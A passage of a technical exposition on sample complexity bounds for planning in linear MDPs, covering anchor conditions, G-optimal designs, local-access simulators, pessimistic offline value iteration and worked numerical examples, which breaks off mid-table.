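As with features that are mixing weights, the error at (x,a) is then a weighted average of the errors at the anchors and cannot exceed the largest of them. Suppose V takes values between 0 and M and the planner splits n draws equally among the anchors. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over d events then show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error at every state and action is at most

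M √( d log(2d/δ) / (2n) ).

Throughout this section, n is the total number of draws.

Yang and Wang's algorithm also lowers each anchor's estimate by its error bound, so that the estimate is below the true value at every anchor. Because the weights are non-negative, it is then below the true value everywhere, and the estimated values can rise towards V⋆ from round to round without overshooting. Their basic algorithm lacks this property, and its sample size grows like 1/(1−γ)⁷, compared with 1/(1−γ)³ for this one.

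*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Linearly-Parameterized MDPs with a Generative Model* (Wang, Yan and Fan, 2022) uses anchors to build an empirical MDP. Under the anchor condition, the transition law at any state-action pair is a mixture of the anchors' transition laws, with weights λᵢ that the planner can compute from φ. Replacing each anchor's law with its observed frequencies therefore gives valid probabilities, and any planning algorithm can solve the empirical MDP. The total sample size is again of order d/((1−γ)³ε²), up to logarithmic factors. The theorem is for finite state sets, and the planning time still grows with the number of states.

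The condition is restrictive because every corner of the smallest polytope containing the feature vectors has to be an anchor. There may be far more than d corners, as Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) point out in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*. If the first feature is constant and the other twenty fill a cube, then d = 21 but there are about a million corners. The theorems still hold with the mixing weights as new features, but the dimension is then about a million instead of 21.

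The dial has no finite set of anchors. Its feature vector is an affine function of (u, u²), so the feature vectors trace an arc of a parabola, and no point of a parabola is an average of other points on it. The next position is drawn from a mixture of three fixed densities, but no setting of the dial produces the middle density alone, since its weight 2u(1−u) never exceeds 1/2. The dial is therefore a counterexample to Wang and colleagues' statement that features which are non-negative and sum to 1 satisfy the anchor condition for any linearly independent choice of pairs.

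### Three settings of the dial

Without anchors, the planner can still interpolate. Suppose it samples the dial at u = 0, 1/2 and 1. It can reach these settings by turning the dial down from x = 0, up from x = 0 and up from x = 1. Every function ⟨φ(x,a), w⟩ is a quadratic in u, and three values determine a quadratic. If the errors at the three settings are e₀, e₁ and e₂, the error at u is

(1−2u)(1−u) e₀ + 4u(1−u) e₁ − u(1−2u) e₂.

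The coefficients sum to 1, but one is negative between the sampled settings. For u between 0 and 1/2, their absolute values sum to 1 + 2u(1−2u), which reaches its maximum of 1.25 at u = 1/4. The other half of the range is symmetric. The error at every state and action is therefore at most 1.25 times the largest error at the three sampled settings. In the previous section, 156,000 draws per pair kept the error at these pairs below 0.12 for all value functions at once, so the error is below 0.15 everywhere.

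Yang and Wang's stronger result does not apply here because one coefficient is negative. At u = 1/4 the coefficients are 3/8, 3/4 and −1/8. Lowering the estimate at u = 1 by 0.8 raises it at u = 1/4 by 0.1, so an estimate that is too low at all three sampled settings can be too high between them. An empirical MDP built with these coefficients could also contain negative probabilities.

Yang and Wang's basic algorithm allows negative coefficients. It requires d sampled pairs whose coefficients have absolute values summing to at most a constant L at every state and action, and its sample size grows in proportion to L². Here L = 1.25, so the algorithm needs about 1.6 times as many samples as it would with L = 1.

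### G-optimal design

For general features, the planner needs a rule for finding good pairs. Statisticians call a plan for distributing measurements a design. In this setting, a design ρ gives each state-action pair a share ρ(x,a) of the n draws. Let

G = Σ ρ(x,a) φ(x,a)φ(x,a)ᵀ

be the average of φφᵀ over the draws. If the errors of individual draws are independent with variance at most σ², the least-squares estimate at a feature vector v has variance at most σ² · vᵀG⁻¹v/n. A G-optimal design minimises the largest value of vᵀG⁻¹v over the feature image.

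Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that this minimum is exactly d, so under an optimal design the variance factor vᵀG⁻¹v/n is at most d/n at every feature vector. No design can do better, because the average of vᵀG⁻¹v over the sampled pairs is the trace of G⁻¹G, which is d, and the largest value is at least the average. A design ρ that maximises log det G reaches d. Moving a small share of its draws to a vector v changes log det G at the rate vᵀG⁻¹v − d, which cannot be positive at a maximum, so vᵀG⁻¹v ≤ d for every v.

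*Best Policy Identification in Linear MDPs* (2022) notes that the theorem holds for a continuous feature map on a compact set as well as for a finite list of states, so it covers the dial. The optimal design for the dial gives one third of the draws to each of u = 0, 1/2 and 1. Then vᵀG⁻¹v is 3 at these settings and between 1.875 and 3 everywhere else.

The pairs with a positive share form the core set. Some optimal design always has at most d(d+1)/2 of them, and allowing vᵀG⁻¹v to reach 2d makes the core set much smaller. Lattimore and colleagues quote a bound of 4d log log d + 16 pairs. For d = 1,000, this bound is about 7,700 pairs, compared with 500,500 for an exactly optimal design. According to *Provably Efficient Reward-Agnostic Navigation with Linear Value Iteration* (2020), about d² + d/τ² samples bring √(vᵀG⁻¹v/n) below a tolerance τ in every feature direction. The d/τ² term follows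 from the variance factor d/n, and the d² term is enough to sample each core pair at least once.

Finding the core set takes computation rather than samples. The usual method, the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, repeatedly shifts weight towards the feature vector with the largest vᵀG⁻¹v. Lattimore and colleagues say it takes about kd² steps for k feature vectors, and they list the need to examine every feature vector as an open problem. When the state space is continuous, each shift requires maximising over the whole space. Lin and colleagues point out that the planner has to compute the design only once, because it depends on φ and not on the data.

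### Fixed queries and the whole feature image

Fix a value function V with values between 0 and M, and a feature vector v at which the planner wants to know the average of V. The error of the least-squares estimate at v is a weighted sum of the n errors of the individual draws, and the squares of the weights sum to vᵀG⁻¹v/n, which is at most d/n under an optimal design. Hoeffding's inequality therefore gives

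Pr( |error at v| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²/(dM²)).

For k feature vectors chosen in advance, a union bound limits all k errors to

t = M √( d log(2k/δ) / (2n) ),

which is of order √(d log k/n). Each query by itself costs a factor of √d compared with estimating a single average from n draws, because the design spreads those draws over d directions.

The bound depends on the number of queries k only through log k, but an infinite feature image needs a different argument. If the image resembles a ball, a net replaces log k with about d, and the bound becomes d/√n. The core set gives the same rate without a net. Lattimore and colleagues show that if the errors at the core pairs are at most b, the error at any other feature vector v is at most b√(vᵀG⁻¹v). The proof writes the error at v as a weighted sum over the core set and applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A union bound over roughly d core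 pairs gives b of order √(d/n) up to logarithms, and the design contributes another factor of √d, for a total of d/√n. The inequality holds for errors of any origin, so the design also amplifies errors in the linear model itself. For the dial, the general factor is √3 ≈ 1.73, while the exact factor from interpolation is 1.25.

Here d/√n is the true order of the error, because each draw gives one number instead of a vector of d numbers. For noise vectors, the correct order was √(d/n), and the larger bound d/√n came from the union bound. When the features fill the unit ball, an optimal design gives n/d draws to each of the d coordinate vectors. If V is 0 or M with equal probability at each of them, the error of each coordinate has standard deviation (M/2)√(d/n). The error vector ŵ − w has a typical length of √d times this, or Md/(2√n), and some feature vector points in its direction. No other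 design makes the expected squared length smaller, because it equals σ² times the trace of G⁻¹, divided by n, and that trace is at least d² when all feature vectors have length at most 1.

The two results agree when both are expressed in total draws. Each noise vector in the earlier section required d draws, one from each coordinate pair, so N vectors require n = dN draws. The error √(d/N) therefore equals d/√n.

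With d = 100, n = 1,000,000, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.014 for one fixed query and 0.023 for a thousand, and the typical error in the worst direction of the ball is 0.05. Lattimore and colleagues note that if the test point comes from the same distribution as the data, the mean squared error is of order d/n even when the worst-case squared error is of order d²/n. The extra factor of √d in the error comes from requiring a guarantee for every state.

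This penalty applies only if the feature image is rich enough. With d anchors, the image lies in a polytope with d corners, and the error everywhere is of order √(d log d/n). This resolves an apparent conflict between two lower bounds. Yang and Wang proved a lower bound of order d/((1−γ)³ε²), which their algorithm matches. *Confident Approximate Policy Iteration for Efficient Local Planning in q^π-realizable MDPs* (Weisz, György and colleagues, 2022) proves a lower bound of order d²/((1−γ)³ε²) for linear MDPs in general, even with a simulator that accepts any state-action pair. Yang and Wang's algorithm can use fewer samples because it requires anchors.

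### Reaching the lower bound with a simulator

The algorithm in *Regularization and Variance-Weighted Regression Achieves Minimax Optimality in Linear MDPs* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2023) uses a number of samples that matches the lower bound of Weisz and colleagues up to logarithmic factors when ε is at most 1−γ. An earlier algorithm that also used a G-optimal design needed 1/(1−γ) times as many samples because it treated the noise as equally large at all state-action pairs.

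Their algorithm first runs value iteration with an ordinary design to get a rough value function. It then estimates the variance of that function's value at the next state, as a linear function of the features. Finally, it divides each feature vector by the estimated standard deviation, computes a new design for the rescaled features and runs value iteration again. The weighting saves samples for the same reason as in the algorithm of He and colleagues. The planner draws fresh samples in every round, so it needs no net over value functions either.

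In tests on 300 random linear MDPs built to be hard, weighting by the true variance brought the policy's loss close to zero with 100 draws per core pair in each round. The version that estimates the variance came close only when it used 100,000 samples per pair for that estimate. With 5,000, the loss was visibly larger.

Planning under constraints requires more samples. In *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025) consider a planner that must also keep a second expected total reward above a threshold. It samples a core set once and reuses the data while it adjusts the weight on the constraint. If violations of up to ε are acceptable, the sample size is of order d²/((1−γ)⁴ε²). If the policy must satisfy the constraint exactly, the sample size grows by a factor of 1/((1−γ)²s²), where s is the largest margin by which any policy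 can exceed the threshold. This factor is 400 when γ = 0.9 and s = 1/2.

### Simulators that restart only from visited states

A G-optimal design requires the planner to list all feature vectors and start the simulator at any state. Many simulators do not allow this, because a valid state, such as the full memory of a running video game, is hard to construct from scratch. Saving a state during a run and reloading it later is much easier. *Efficient Local Planning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) uses the term "local access" for the setting where the planner may query any action, but only at its initial states or at states the simulator has already returned.

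A planner with local access can build its core set while planning. It keeps the regression matrix Λ for the current core pairs and simulates its policy from them. Whenever a simulation reaches a pair for which φᵀΛ⁻¹φ exceeds a threshold, the planner adds that pair to the core set and restarts. Each addition raises log det Λ by at least a fixed amount, and the determinant bound from the analysis of LSVI-UCB limits the total increase, so the core set never exceeds about d pairs, up to a logarithmic factor.

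In the dial example, restricting the planner to local access makes almost no difference. From x = 0 the planner can immediately query u = 0 and u = 1/2. It never reaches x = 1 exactly, but the highest of 100 positions drawn at u = 1/2 is typically about 0.987. Turning the dial up from there gives u ≈ 0.993, and interpolating from this setting instead of u = 1 barely raises the factor of 1.25.

Weisz and colleagues give the best guarantee for local access. Their algorithm changes the action in a state only when the estimated improvement exceeds the possible error. With about d/((1−γ)⁴ω²) queries, its policy loses at most about ω√d/(1−γ) from the given initial state. A loss of ε therefore requires ω of order ε(1−γ)/√d, which makes the number of queries about d²/((1−γ)⁶ε²). The paper describes the gap to its lower bound as a factor of 1/(1−γ)², but after this substitution it is 1/(1−γ)³.

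Without a simulator, the agent cannot even restart. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (2021) notes that the agent then has no access to the full set of feature vectors, so it instead uses a separate G-optimal design over the actions available in each state it reaches. Such a design covers the directions that differ between actions, but the agent still has to find the states.

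### Data that someone else collected

Hospital records and driving logs come from decisions that other people made, and the planner cannot add to them. It can still compute Λ from the recorded feature vectors. As in LSVI-UCB, the estimation error at (x,a) is at most β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) with high probability. Coverage therefore means having enough data along each relevant feature direction. If the data contain nothing along a direction, the error bound in that direction does not shrink, however many records there are.

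Suppose the dial's operators always turned it down, so that all the data have u ≤ 1/2, split equally among u = 0, 1/4 and 1/2. A table of separate averages would have no data on turning the dial up from a position above 0. The linear model can still extrapolate, because three settings determine the quadratic, but its estimate at u = 1 weights the values at those settings by 3, −8 and 6, so errors in them can grow by a factor of 17. The variance factor at u = 1 is 327/n, compared with 3/n under the optimal design, so matching that design's precision there takes 109 times as many records. The optimal policy always turns the dial up, which keeps u in the region that the data cover worst.

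Acting greedily on such estimates is risky because maxima over noisy estimates are biased upwards, most of all where data are scarce, and an offline planner cannot correct the errors by trying the actions. Ying Jin, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang (2021) therefore reversed the sign of the exploration bonus. Their pessimistic value iteration works backwards from the last step and sets

Q_h(x,a) = ⟨φ(x,a), w⟩ − β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ),

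clipped to the possible range of values.

To see what this achieves, write Γ for the penalty and suppose that it exceeds the estimation error at every state, action and step. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Markov Decision Process*, call such a Γ an uncertainty quantifier. Backward induction then shows that Q_h never exceeds the true Q-function of the greedy policy, so this policy earns at least its estimated value. At each step, Q_h is also at most 2Γ below the exact reward plus the exact average of the next estimated value. Following the optimal policy from the start and adding up these gaps gives

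V⋆(x) − V^π̂(x) ≤ 2 · (expected sum of Γ along the optimal policy's path from x).

This bound depends on the data's coverage only along the optimal policy's path. The data may be poor elsewhere, because the penalty keeps the planner from choosing actions whose value is too uncertain. The same proof works with any other policy in place of the optimal one, so the planner does almost as well as the best policy that the data cover.

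To get a rate, suppose that there are N recorded episodes and that, at every step, Λ is at least cN times the average of φφᵀ along the optimal policy's path, for some c > 0. Then the expected value of √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) along that path is at most √(d/(cN)) at each step. The value functions contain the data-dependent penalty, so β must be of order dH, for the same reason as in LSVI-UCB. Summing over H steps gives a loss of order √(d³H⁴/(cN)), so about d³H⁴/(cε²) episodes are enough for a loss of ε.

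Zhang and colleagues adapt the method to records in which many rewards are missing. They apply it to treatment choices for multiple sclerosis, where the reward comes from a disability score that doctors assess only at some visits, while diagnoses and treatments are recorded throughout. The algorithm has one penalty for the reward, which only visits with a score reduce, and another for the continuation value, which every recorded transition reduces. When the reward is always observed and is linear in the same features as the transitions, the loss has the same order as in the original method.

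Methods without pessimism generally need broader coverage. *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yin and Wang, 2021) shows that, for finite MDPs, planning in the empirical MDP takes about H²/(pε²) episodes, where p is the smallest positive frequency of any state-action pair in the data. With H = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is ten million episodes if the data cover a thousand pairs evenly. It is ten billion if one pair has a frequency of one in a million, even if no good policy uses that pair. Any method that plans with an estimated model needs S times as many episodes to estimate the values of all policies accurately, instead of only the near-optimal ones.

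Coverage of individual actions is impossible when actions are continuous. Haußmann, Çelikok and Kandemir (2026), in *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data*, point out that a greedy policy picks a single action in each state, while exploration with, say, Gaussian noise picks that exact action with probability zero. The usual coverage coefficients, which are ratios of densities, are then infinite. If the errors are only Lipschitz in an action with d_A components, the best possible loss after N transitions shrinks like N^(−1/(d_A+2)). For a robot arm with six motors, halving the loss takes 256 times as much data. If small errors on the data imply small errors at the greedy actions, as good coverage of feature directions can ensure in a linear model, the rate is N^(−1/2) and halving the loss takes four times as much data.

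### What each kind of access costs

The table compares upper bounds on the number of transitions needed for a policy loss of ε, without constants and logarithms. The last column uses d = 10, ε = 0.1 and a horizon of 10, so γ = 0.9 in the discounted problems. The exploration row converts LSVI-UCB's regret bound into a bound on policy loss by playing the policy from a randomly chosen episode. This takes d³H⁴/ε² episodes for an expected loss of ε. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) lists the same figure.

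| Access to the environment | Transitions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator at any pair, d anchors (Yang and Wang) | d/((1−γ)³ε²) | 10⁶ |
| Simulator at any pair, general features (Kitamura and colleagues) | d²/((1−γ)³ε²) | 10⁷ |
| Simulator at visited states only (Weisz and colleagues) | d²/((1−γ)⁶ε²) | 10¹⁰ |
| Exploration without a simulator (LSVI-UCB) | d³H⁵/ε² | 10¹⁰ |
| Recorded episodes with coverage c (pessimistic value iteration) | d³H⁵/(cε²) | 10¹⁰/c |

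The first two rows guarantee a small loss from every state, and the other three only from given initial states. The factor of 1,000 between the second and third rows comes from the available proofs, and local access may not require it. Weisz and colleagues assume only that every policy's Q-function is close to linear, which is weaker than assuming a linear MDP, and their lower bound for exactly linear features does not rule out a local planner that matches the second row. In the last row, the dependence on 1/c is unavoidable in general, because the planner cannot learn about directions missing from the records.

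## Turning estimation error into policy loss and a sample size

Concentration inequalities bound the errors of estimated averages, but a planning guarantee must bound the reward that the policy loses. The errors of single Bellman updates accumulate in the Q-function, and acting greedily on that Q-function then reduces the reward. Each of these two stages can multiply the error by 1/(1−γ). The simplest proof therefore requires a number of samples proportional to 1/(1−γ)⁷. Better algorithms and sharper proofs reduce this to 1/(1−γ)³, which is the best possible.

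### Errors in repeated updates

The planner starts from Q₀ = 0. In round k it computes V_k(x) = max_a Q_k(x,a), estimates the average of V_k over next states, and sets Q_{k+1} to the reward plus γ times this estimate, clipped to the range from 0 to 1/(1−γ). Suppose that each update differs from the exact one by at most ξ at every state and action, and let e_k be the largest difference between Q_k and Q⋆. An exact update multiplies this difference by at most γ, and clipping cannot increase it because Q⋆ lies in the same range. Hence e_{k+1} ≤ γe_k + ξ, and after K rounds

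e_K ≤ ξ(1 + γ + … + γ^(K−1)) + γ^K e₀ ≤ ξ/(1−γ) + γ^K/(1−γ).

The second term comes from the arbitrary starting point and vanishes as K grows. The first term remains, so extra rounds cannot make up for inaccurate updates. An error made i rounds before the end has weight γⁱ.

The first term is tight, because if every update is too high by exactly ξ, then Q_k converges to Q⋆ + ξ/(1−γ). This error is harmless because it adds the same constant to every action's value, which leaves the greedy policy unchanged. Policy loss comes from errors that favour one action over another.

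### From the Q-function to the policy

Let π be the greedy policy for Q_K, and write e for e_K. In a state x, let b be the optimal action and a the action that π picks. Then

Q⋆(x,b) ≤ Q_K(x,b) + e ≤ Q_K(x,a) + e ≤ Q⋆(x,a) + 2e.

Choosing a once and acting optimally afterwards therefore costs at most 2e. But π may make such a mistake at every step, and a mistake t steps ahead has weight γᵗ, so

V⋆(x) − V^π(x) ≤ 2e(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2e/(1−γ).

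This factor can arise even in an MDP with one state and two actions, with rewards 1 and 1 − Δ. The optimal Q-values differ by Δ, because Q⋆ is the value of taking an action once and acting optimally afterwards. If the better action's Q-value is underestimated and the worse action's is overestimated, each by just over Δ/2, the greedy policy takes the worse action at every step and loses Δ/(1−γ) in value.

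Putting the two stages together, the policy loses at most 2(ξ + γ^K)/(1−γ)².

### A sample size for the dial

In the dial example, γ = 0.5, the allowed policy loss is ε = 0.1 and the failure probability is δ = 0.05. In every round, the planner draws a fresh batch of samples at the settings u = 0, 1/2 and 1 and interpolates between the three sample means.

With γ = 0.5, the greedy policy loses at most four times the Q-error, so a Q-error of at most 0.025 keeps the loss within 0.1. We allot half of this Q-error to the starting point and half to sampling. Values never exceed 2, so the starting error after K rounds is at most 2/2^K, which first falls below 0.0125 at K = 8.

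The sampling half requires ξ/(1−γ) ≤ 0.0125, or ξ ≤ 0.00625. Interpolation multiplies the largest error of the three sample means by at most 1.25, and the update multiplies it by γ = 0.5. Each sample mean may therefore be off by up to t = 0.00625/(0.5 · 1.25) = 0.01.

Three settings and eight rounds make 24 sample means. Each batch is independent of the value function that the planner averages over it, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give

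n = (2²/(2 · 0.01²)) · log(2 · 24/0.05) = 20,000 · log 960 ≈ 137,000

draws per setting and round. Multiplying by 24 gives 3.3 million draws in all. The same calculation for γ = 0.9 ends very differently:

| Quantity | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible value, 1/(1−γ) | 2 | 10 |
| Allowed Q-error, ε(1−γ)/2 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| Rounds K | 8 | 79 |
| Allowed error per update, ξ | 0.00625 | 0.00025 |
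| Allowed error per sample mean, t | 0.01 | 0.00022 |
| Draws per setting and round | 137,000 | 9.3 billion |
| Total draws | 3.3 million | 2.2 trillion |

### Seven powers of the horizon

Write H for the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), L for the interpolation factor, m for the number of sampled pairs and n for the draws per pair and round. Substituting Hoeffding's bound into the chain gives a statistical term in the policy loss of

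2γLH³ √( log(2mK/δ) / (2n) ).

One of the three powers of H comes from accumulation over rounds, one from acting greedily, and one from the range of the value function, which enters through Hoeffding's inequality. Solving for n squares all three, giving H⁶, and drawing fresh samples in each of roughly H log(1/ε) rounds adds a seventh power.

Going from γ = 0.5 to γ = 0.9 multiplies H by 5 and H⁷ by about 78,000. The total in the table grows by a factor of about 670,000 because γ itself, the number of rounds and the logarithm in the union bound also contribute. Part of the increase comes from a stricter goal, since a loss of 0.1 is 5% of the largest possible value when γ = 0.5 but only 1% when γ = 0.9. Allowing a 5% loss in both cases reduces the total for γ = 0.9 from 2.2 trillion to about 70 billion.

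Yang and Wang's basic algorithm follows the same procedure, so this count explains the seventh power in its sample size. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) lists the same power for Phased Q-learning, a 1999 method for finite MDPs. For γ = 0.99, Yang and Wang's improved algorithm needs 10⁸ times fewer samples than their basic one, up to constants and logarithms.

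### What the worst-case bound wastes

Some of the 3.3 million draws are unnecessary. After eight rounds the starting error is already below 0.008, so half the error allowance is more than it needs. Running ten rounds and giving the rest of the allowance to sampling cuts the total to 1.25 million. Errors in early rounds also have little effect on the final error, so drawing fewer samples in those rounds cuts the total further, to about 600,000. The first round needs no draws because it averages the zero function.

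Hoeffding's inequality wastes more draws because it has to allow for a value function that jumps between 0 and 2 with equal probability, which has standard deviation 1. The dial's optimal value function, V⋆, has a standard deviation of at most 0.24 at the three sampled settings. Bernstein's inequality, which Chen and colleagues use for this purpose, replaces most of the dependence on the range with the variance. For a function with the variance of V⋆, it requires about 10,400 draws per setting and round to reach an error of 0.01, compared with 137,000 under Hoeffding's inequality. When γ = 0.9, the gap widens to 29 million against 9.3 billion, because the theoretical range grows to 10 while the standard deviation is only 0.27. The planner does not have to know the variance in advance, because an empirical version of Bernstein's inequality uses the sample variance, with slightly larger constants.

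The accumulation factor is also pessimistic for fresh samples. Independent errors with mean zero partly cancel, and if they all have the same standard deviation, their discounted sum has a standard deviation about 1/√(1−γ²) times as large. For γ = 0.9, this factor is 2.3, compared with 10 in the worst case.

The dial example gains most at the greedy step. At γ = 0.5 its optimal weights are about (0.53, 0.63, 1.75). Turning the dial up is again always best, and the advantage of doing so is never below 0.354. Any Q-error below 0.177 therefore gives exactly the optimal policy, whereas the general bound requires 0.025. Five rounds with 38,000 draws in total are enough to reach the 0.177 tolerance, even with Hoeffding's inequality.

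This advantage need not be known in advance, because it can be checked after planning. If the Q-error is at most e and the estimated advantage exceeds 2e at every position, the greedy policy is optimal. For the dial, the check is certain to succeed once e is below 0.0886, which takes about 190,000 draws. The check is easy to carry out because the estimated Q-function is quadratic in u. None of this improves the worst-case theorem, which must also hold for problems in which two actions are almost equally good everywhere.

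### From seven powers to three

Reusing one batch of data in all rounds, with a net over value functions, removes the factor for the number of rounds. For the dial at γ = 0.5, this only reduces the total from 3.3 to 2.5 million draws, because covering the value functions takes almost as many draws as eight fresh batches. At γ = 0.9 the total falls from 2.2 trillion to about 185 billion.

Comparing policies directly removes two more powers. Suppose π̂ is optimal in the empirical MDP, and write V̂ for values computed there. For the optimal policy π⋆,

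V⋆ − V^π̂ = (V^π⋆ − V̂^π⋆) + (V̂^π⋆ − V̂^π̂) + (V̂^π̂ − V^π̂).

The middle bracket is never positive because π̂ is optimal in the empirical MDP. The loss is therefore at most the sum of two policy evaluation errors, without the factor 2/(1−γ) for acting greedily. The last bracket involves a policy that depends on the data, so proofs of this type need a device such as the absorbing copies of the MDP that Agarwal and colleagues introduced.

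Policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates a policy and then acts greedily on the result, can also be modified to save this factor of H. If each evaluation is accurate to within ω, the usual guarantee bounds the loss by order ωH². The cautious updates of Weisz and colleagues reduce this to order ωH but need about H times as much memory.

The last saving concerns the variance. Chen and colleagues write the error in evaluating a fixed policy as a discounted sum of one-step estimation errors along the policy's path. Suppose first that the next state's value has a standard deviation of order H at every step. Each one-step error is then of order H/√n, and the sum is of order H²/√n. Keeping the sum below ε therefore requires a sample size per pair of order H⁴/ε².

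But the variance cannot be that large at every step. The total discounted reward lies between 0 and H, so its own variance is at most of order H², and it has to accommodate the variances of all the steps. Writing σ_t² for the variance of the next value at step t, Chen and colleagues show that the expected sum of γᵗσ_t² is at most 2H²/γ². Jensen's inequality then bounds the expected sum of γᵗσ_t by

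√H · √(2H²/γ²) = √2 · H^(3/2)/γ.

The sample size per pair falls to order H³/ε². For γ = 0.9, the sum of standard deviations is at most 50, compared with 100 under the cruder argument. For γ = 0.99, the two bounds are about 1,430 and 10,000, so the cruder argument requires 49 times as many samples.

This argument still has a gap because the path follows the empirical MDP, while the variance bound applies to the true one. The difference is negligible with enough data, but the best earlier theorem for finite MDPs required at least about H² draws per state-action pair, a serious restriction. Ignoring logarithms, Li and colleagues lowered this threshold to about H, or from 10,000 to 100 when γ = 0.99. They treat the standard deviation at each state as a new reward, bound the error in evaluating that reward by the same argument, and repeat. One version of their algorithm also adds a small random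 amount to each reward so that near-ties between policies do not make the planner's choice too sensitive to individual samples.

### Why three powers remain

An example with a single state shows where H³ comes from. Suppose a machine yields a reward of 1 per step, survives each step with probability p, and yields nothing after it fails. Its value is 1/(1−γp). If p is close to γ, a small change in p changes the value by about H²/4 times as much. The survival frequency in n draws has a standard deviation of about 1/√(Hn), because the probability of failure is about 1/H. The value estimate is therefore off by about H^(3/2)/(4√n), and reducing the error to ε takes roughly H³/(16ε²) draws. With p = γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, using the exact derivative and variance gives about 5,600 draws.

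A planner choosing between two machines with slightly different survival probabilities has to resolve this difference, whatever algorithm it uses. Yang and Wang's lower bound extends the problem to linear features by dividing the states into classes and giving each class an indicator feature. This reduces the linear problem to a finite MDP with d state-action pairs. For all sufficiently small ε, any planner that draws fewer than a constant times

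d / ((1−γ)³ε² log(1/ε))

samples fails on some problem with probability at least 1/3. Indicator features have anchors, so the bound applies even to planners that assume them.

### The best known results with a simulator

Wang and colleagues match this lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, by planning in an empirical MDP built from d anchors. Under the same condition, they analyse ordinary Q-learning, which updates its estimates directly from samples. It needs d/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples to estimate Q⋆ for ε up to 1. They note that this dependence on the horizon cannot be improved for Q-learning, so a better proof would not remove the fourth power.

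Each of these results holds for a limited range of accuracies and under its own assumptions:

| Result | Total samples | Accuracy range | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, upper bound | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | ε up to 1/(1−γ) | Finite MDP |
| Wang and colleagues, upper bound | d/((1−γ)³ε²) | ε up to 1/√(1−γ) | Finite state set, d anchors, known rewards |
| Yang and Wang, lower bound | d/((1−γ)³ε²) | Sufficiently small ε | Linear transitions |
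| Kitamura and colleagues, upper bound | d²/((1−γ)³ε²) | ε up to 1−γ | Linear MDP, access to near-optimal designs |
| Weisz and colleagues, lower bound | d²/((1−γ)³ε²) | ε below 0.05γ/((1−γ)(1+γ)²) | d ≥ 3, γ ≥ 7/12, δ ≤ 0.08 |

At γ = 0.9, Wang and colleagues' theorem covers losses up to 3.2, while Kitamura and colleagues' covers losses only up to 0.1. Weisz and colleagues' lower bound applies up to about 0.125, so a target loss of 0.1 is just within the range of both anchor-free results. The lower bound does not apply to the dial at γ = 0.5, which is below its threshold of 7/12.

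Without anchors, an ordinary optimal design passes the noise of the worst core pair on to every state, so Kitamura and colleagues weight their design by estimated standard deviations. Estimating these takes few samples compared with the main run. A rough value function takes d²H³/ε samples and the variance estimate takes d²H². The main run then takes d²H³/ε². With d = H = 10 and ε = 0.1, these come to 1 million, 10,000 and 10 million samples, before constants and logarithms.

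Kitamura and colleagues' guarantee applies to a policy that changes over time, following the last computed policy at the first step, the one before it at the second, and so on. They expect a similar theorem to hold for the last policy alone, but only for a different range of ε.

Liu and colleagues' 2025 algorithm for constrained problems also works without anchors, but its sample size exceeds the lower bound for unconstrained problems by a factor of 1/(1−γ), even when small constraint violations are allowed. For finite MDPs, the same framework's sample size scales as 1/(1−γ)³, so the extra factor appears only with general linear features, probably because the regression does not weight samples by variance.

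For the dial, with d = 3, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the optimal algorithm's sample-size expression d²/((1−γ)³ε²) equals 900,000, compared with 2.2 trillion for the elementary chain. This comparison overstates the optimal algorithm's advantage, because the theorems leave out constants and logarithms. Wang and colleagues, for instance, say only that their constant is "sufficiently large". The elementary chain calls for more samples than necessary, but it gives a number that a planner can use.

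### Statistical terms by setting

The table shows how the policy loss shrinks with the total number of transitions n, up to constant and logarithmic factors. H is the effective horizon in the simulator setting and the episode length in the other two. c measures how well recorded data cover the optimal policy's path. The example uses d = H = 10 and n = 10⁹.

| Setting | Statistical term | Example | Part due to covering | Best possible |
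|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, d anchors | √(dH³/n) | 0.003 | None | √(dH³/n) |
| Simulator, general design | d√(H³/n) | 0.01 | None | d√(H³/n) |
| Recorded data, pessimistic value iteration | √(d³H⁵/(cn)) | 0.32/√c | √d | The factor 1/√c must remain |
| Exploration, LSVI-UCB | √(d³H⁵/n) | 0.32 | √d | d√(H⁴/n) |

The two simulator results avoid a net over value functions. Wang and colleagues use a leave-one-out argument, and Kitamura and colleagues use fresh samples. The lower bound shows that no planner can avoid the extra √d for a general design, so it is not just a by-product of covering the feature image.

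For exploration and recorded data, one factor of √d comes from the proof, which uses a net over the possible bonus or penalty matrices. For exploration, the variance-weighted algorithm of He and colleagues removes this factor when the number of episodes is large.

LSVI-UCB's sample size has an extra power of H compared with finite MDPs, probably because the algorithm allows for noise of size H at every step. The variance argument removes the same waste for a simulator. Steier attributes the extra power to correlated errors between states that share features, which is doubtful because the variance-weighted algorithm uses the same shared features, yet its long-run rate of d²H³/ε² episodes has the same power of H as the optimal rate for finite MDPs.

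Even the best possible term for exploration is √H larger than the one for a simulator with general features. Most of the theory for episodes lets the transition law change at each step, so the agent must learn H laws from the same n transitions. Li and colleagues make the same adjustment for finite MDPs, multiplying sample sizes by H when they convert results from a fixed transition law to a changing one. This factor comes from the harder problem, so a finer net or a sharper inequality cannot remove it.

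## Checking the boundedness conditions

Every sample size so far depends on bounds that theorems usually state in one line, such as rewards between 0 and 1 and feature vectors of length at most 1. To check a theorem, we must find the step that uses each bound, because some bounds matter far more than others and authors often state one of them too weakly.

| Bounded quantity | Usual condition | Where the proof uses it |
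|---|---|---|
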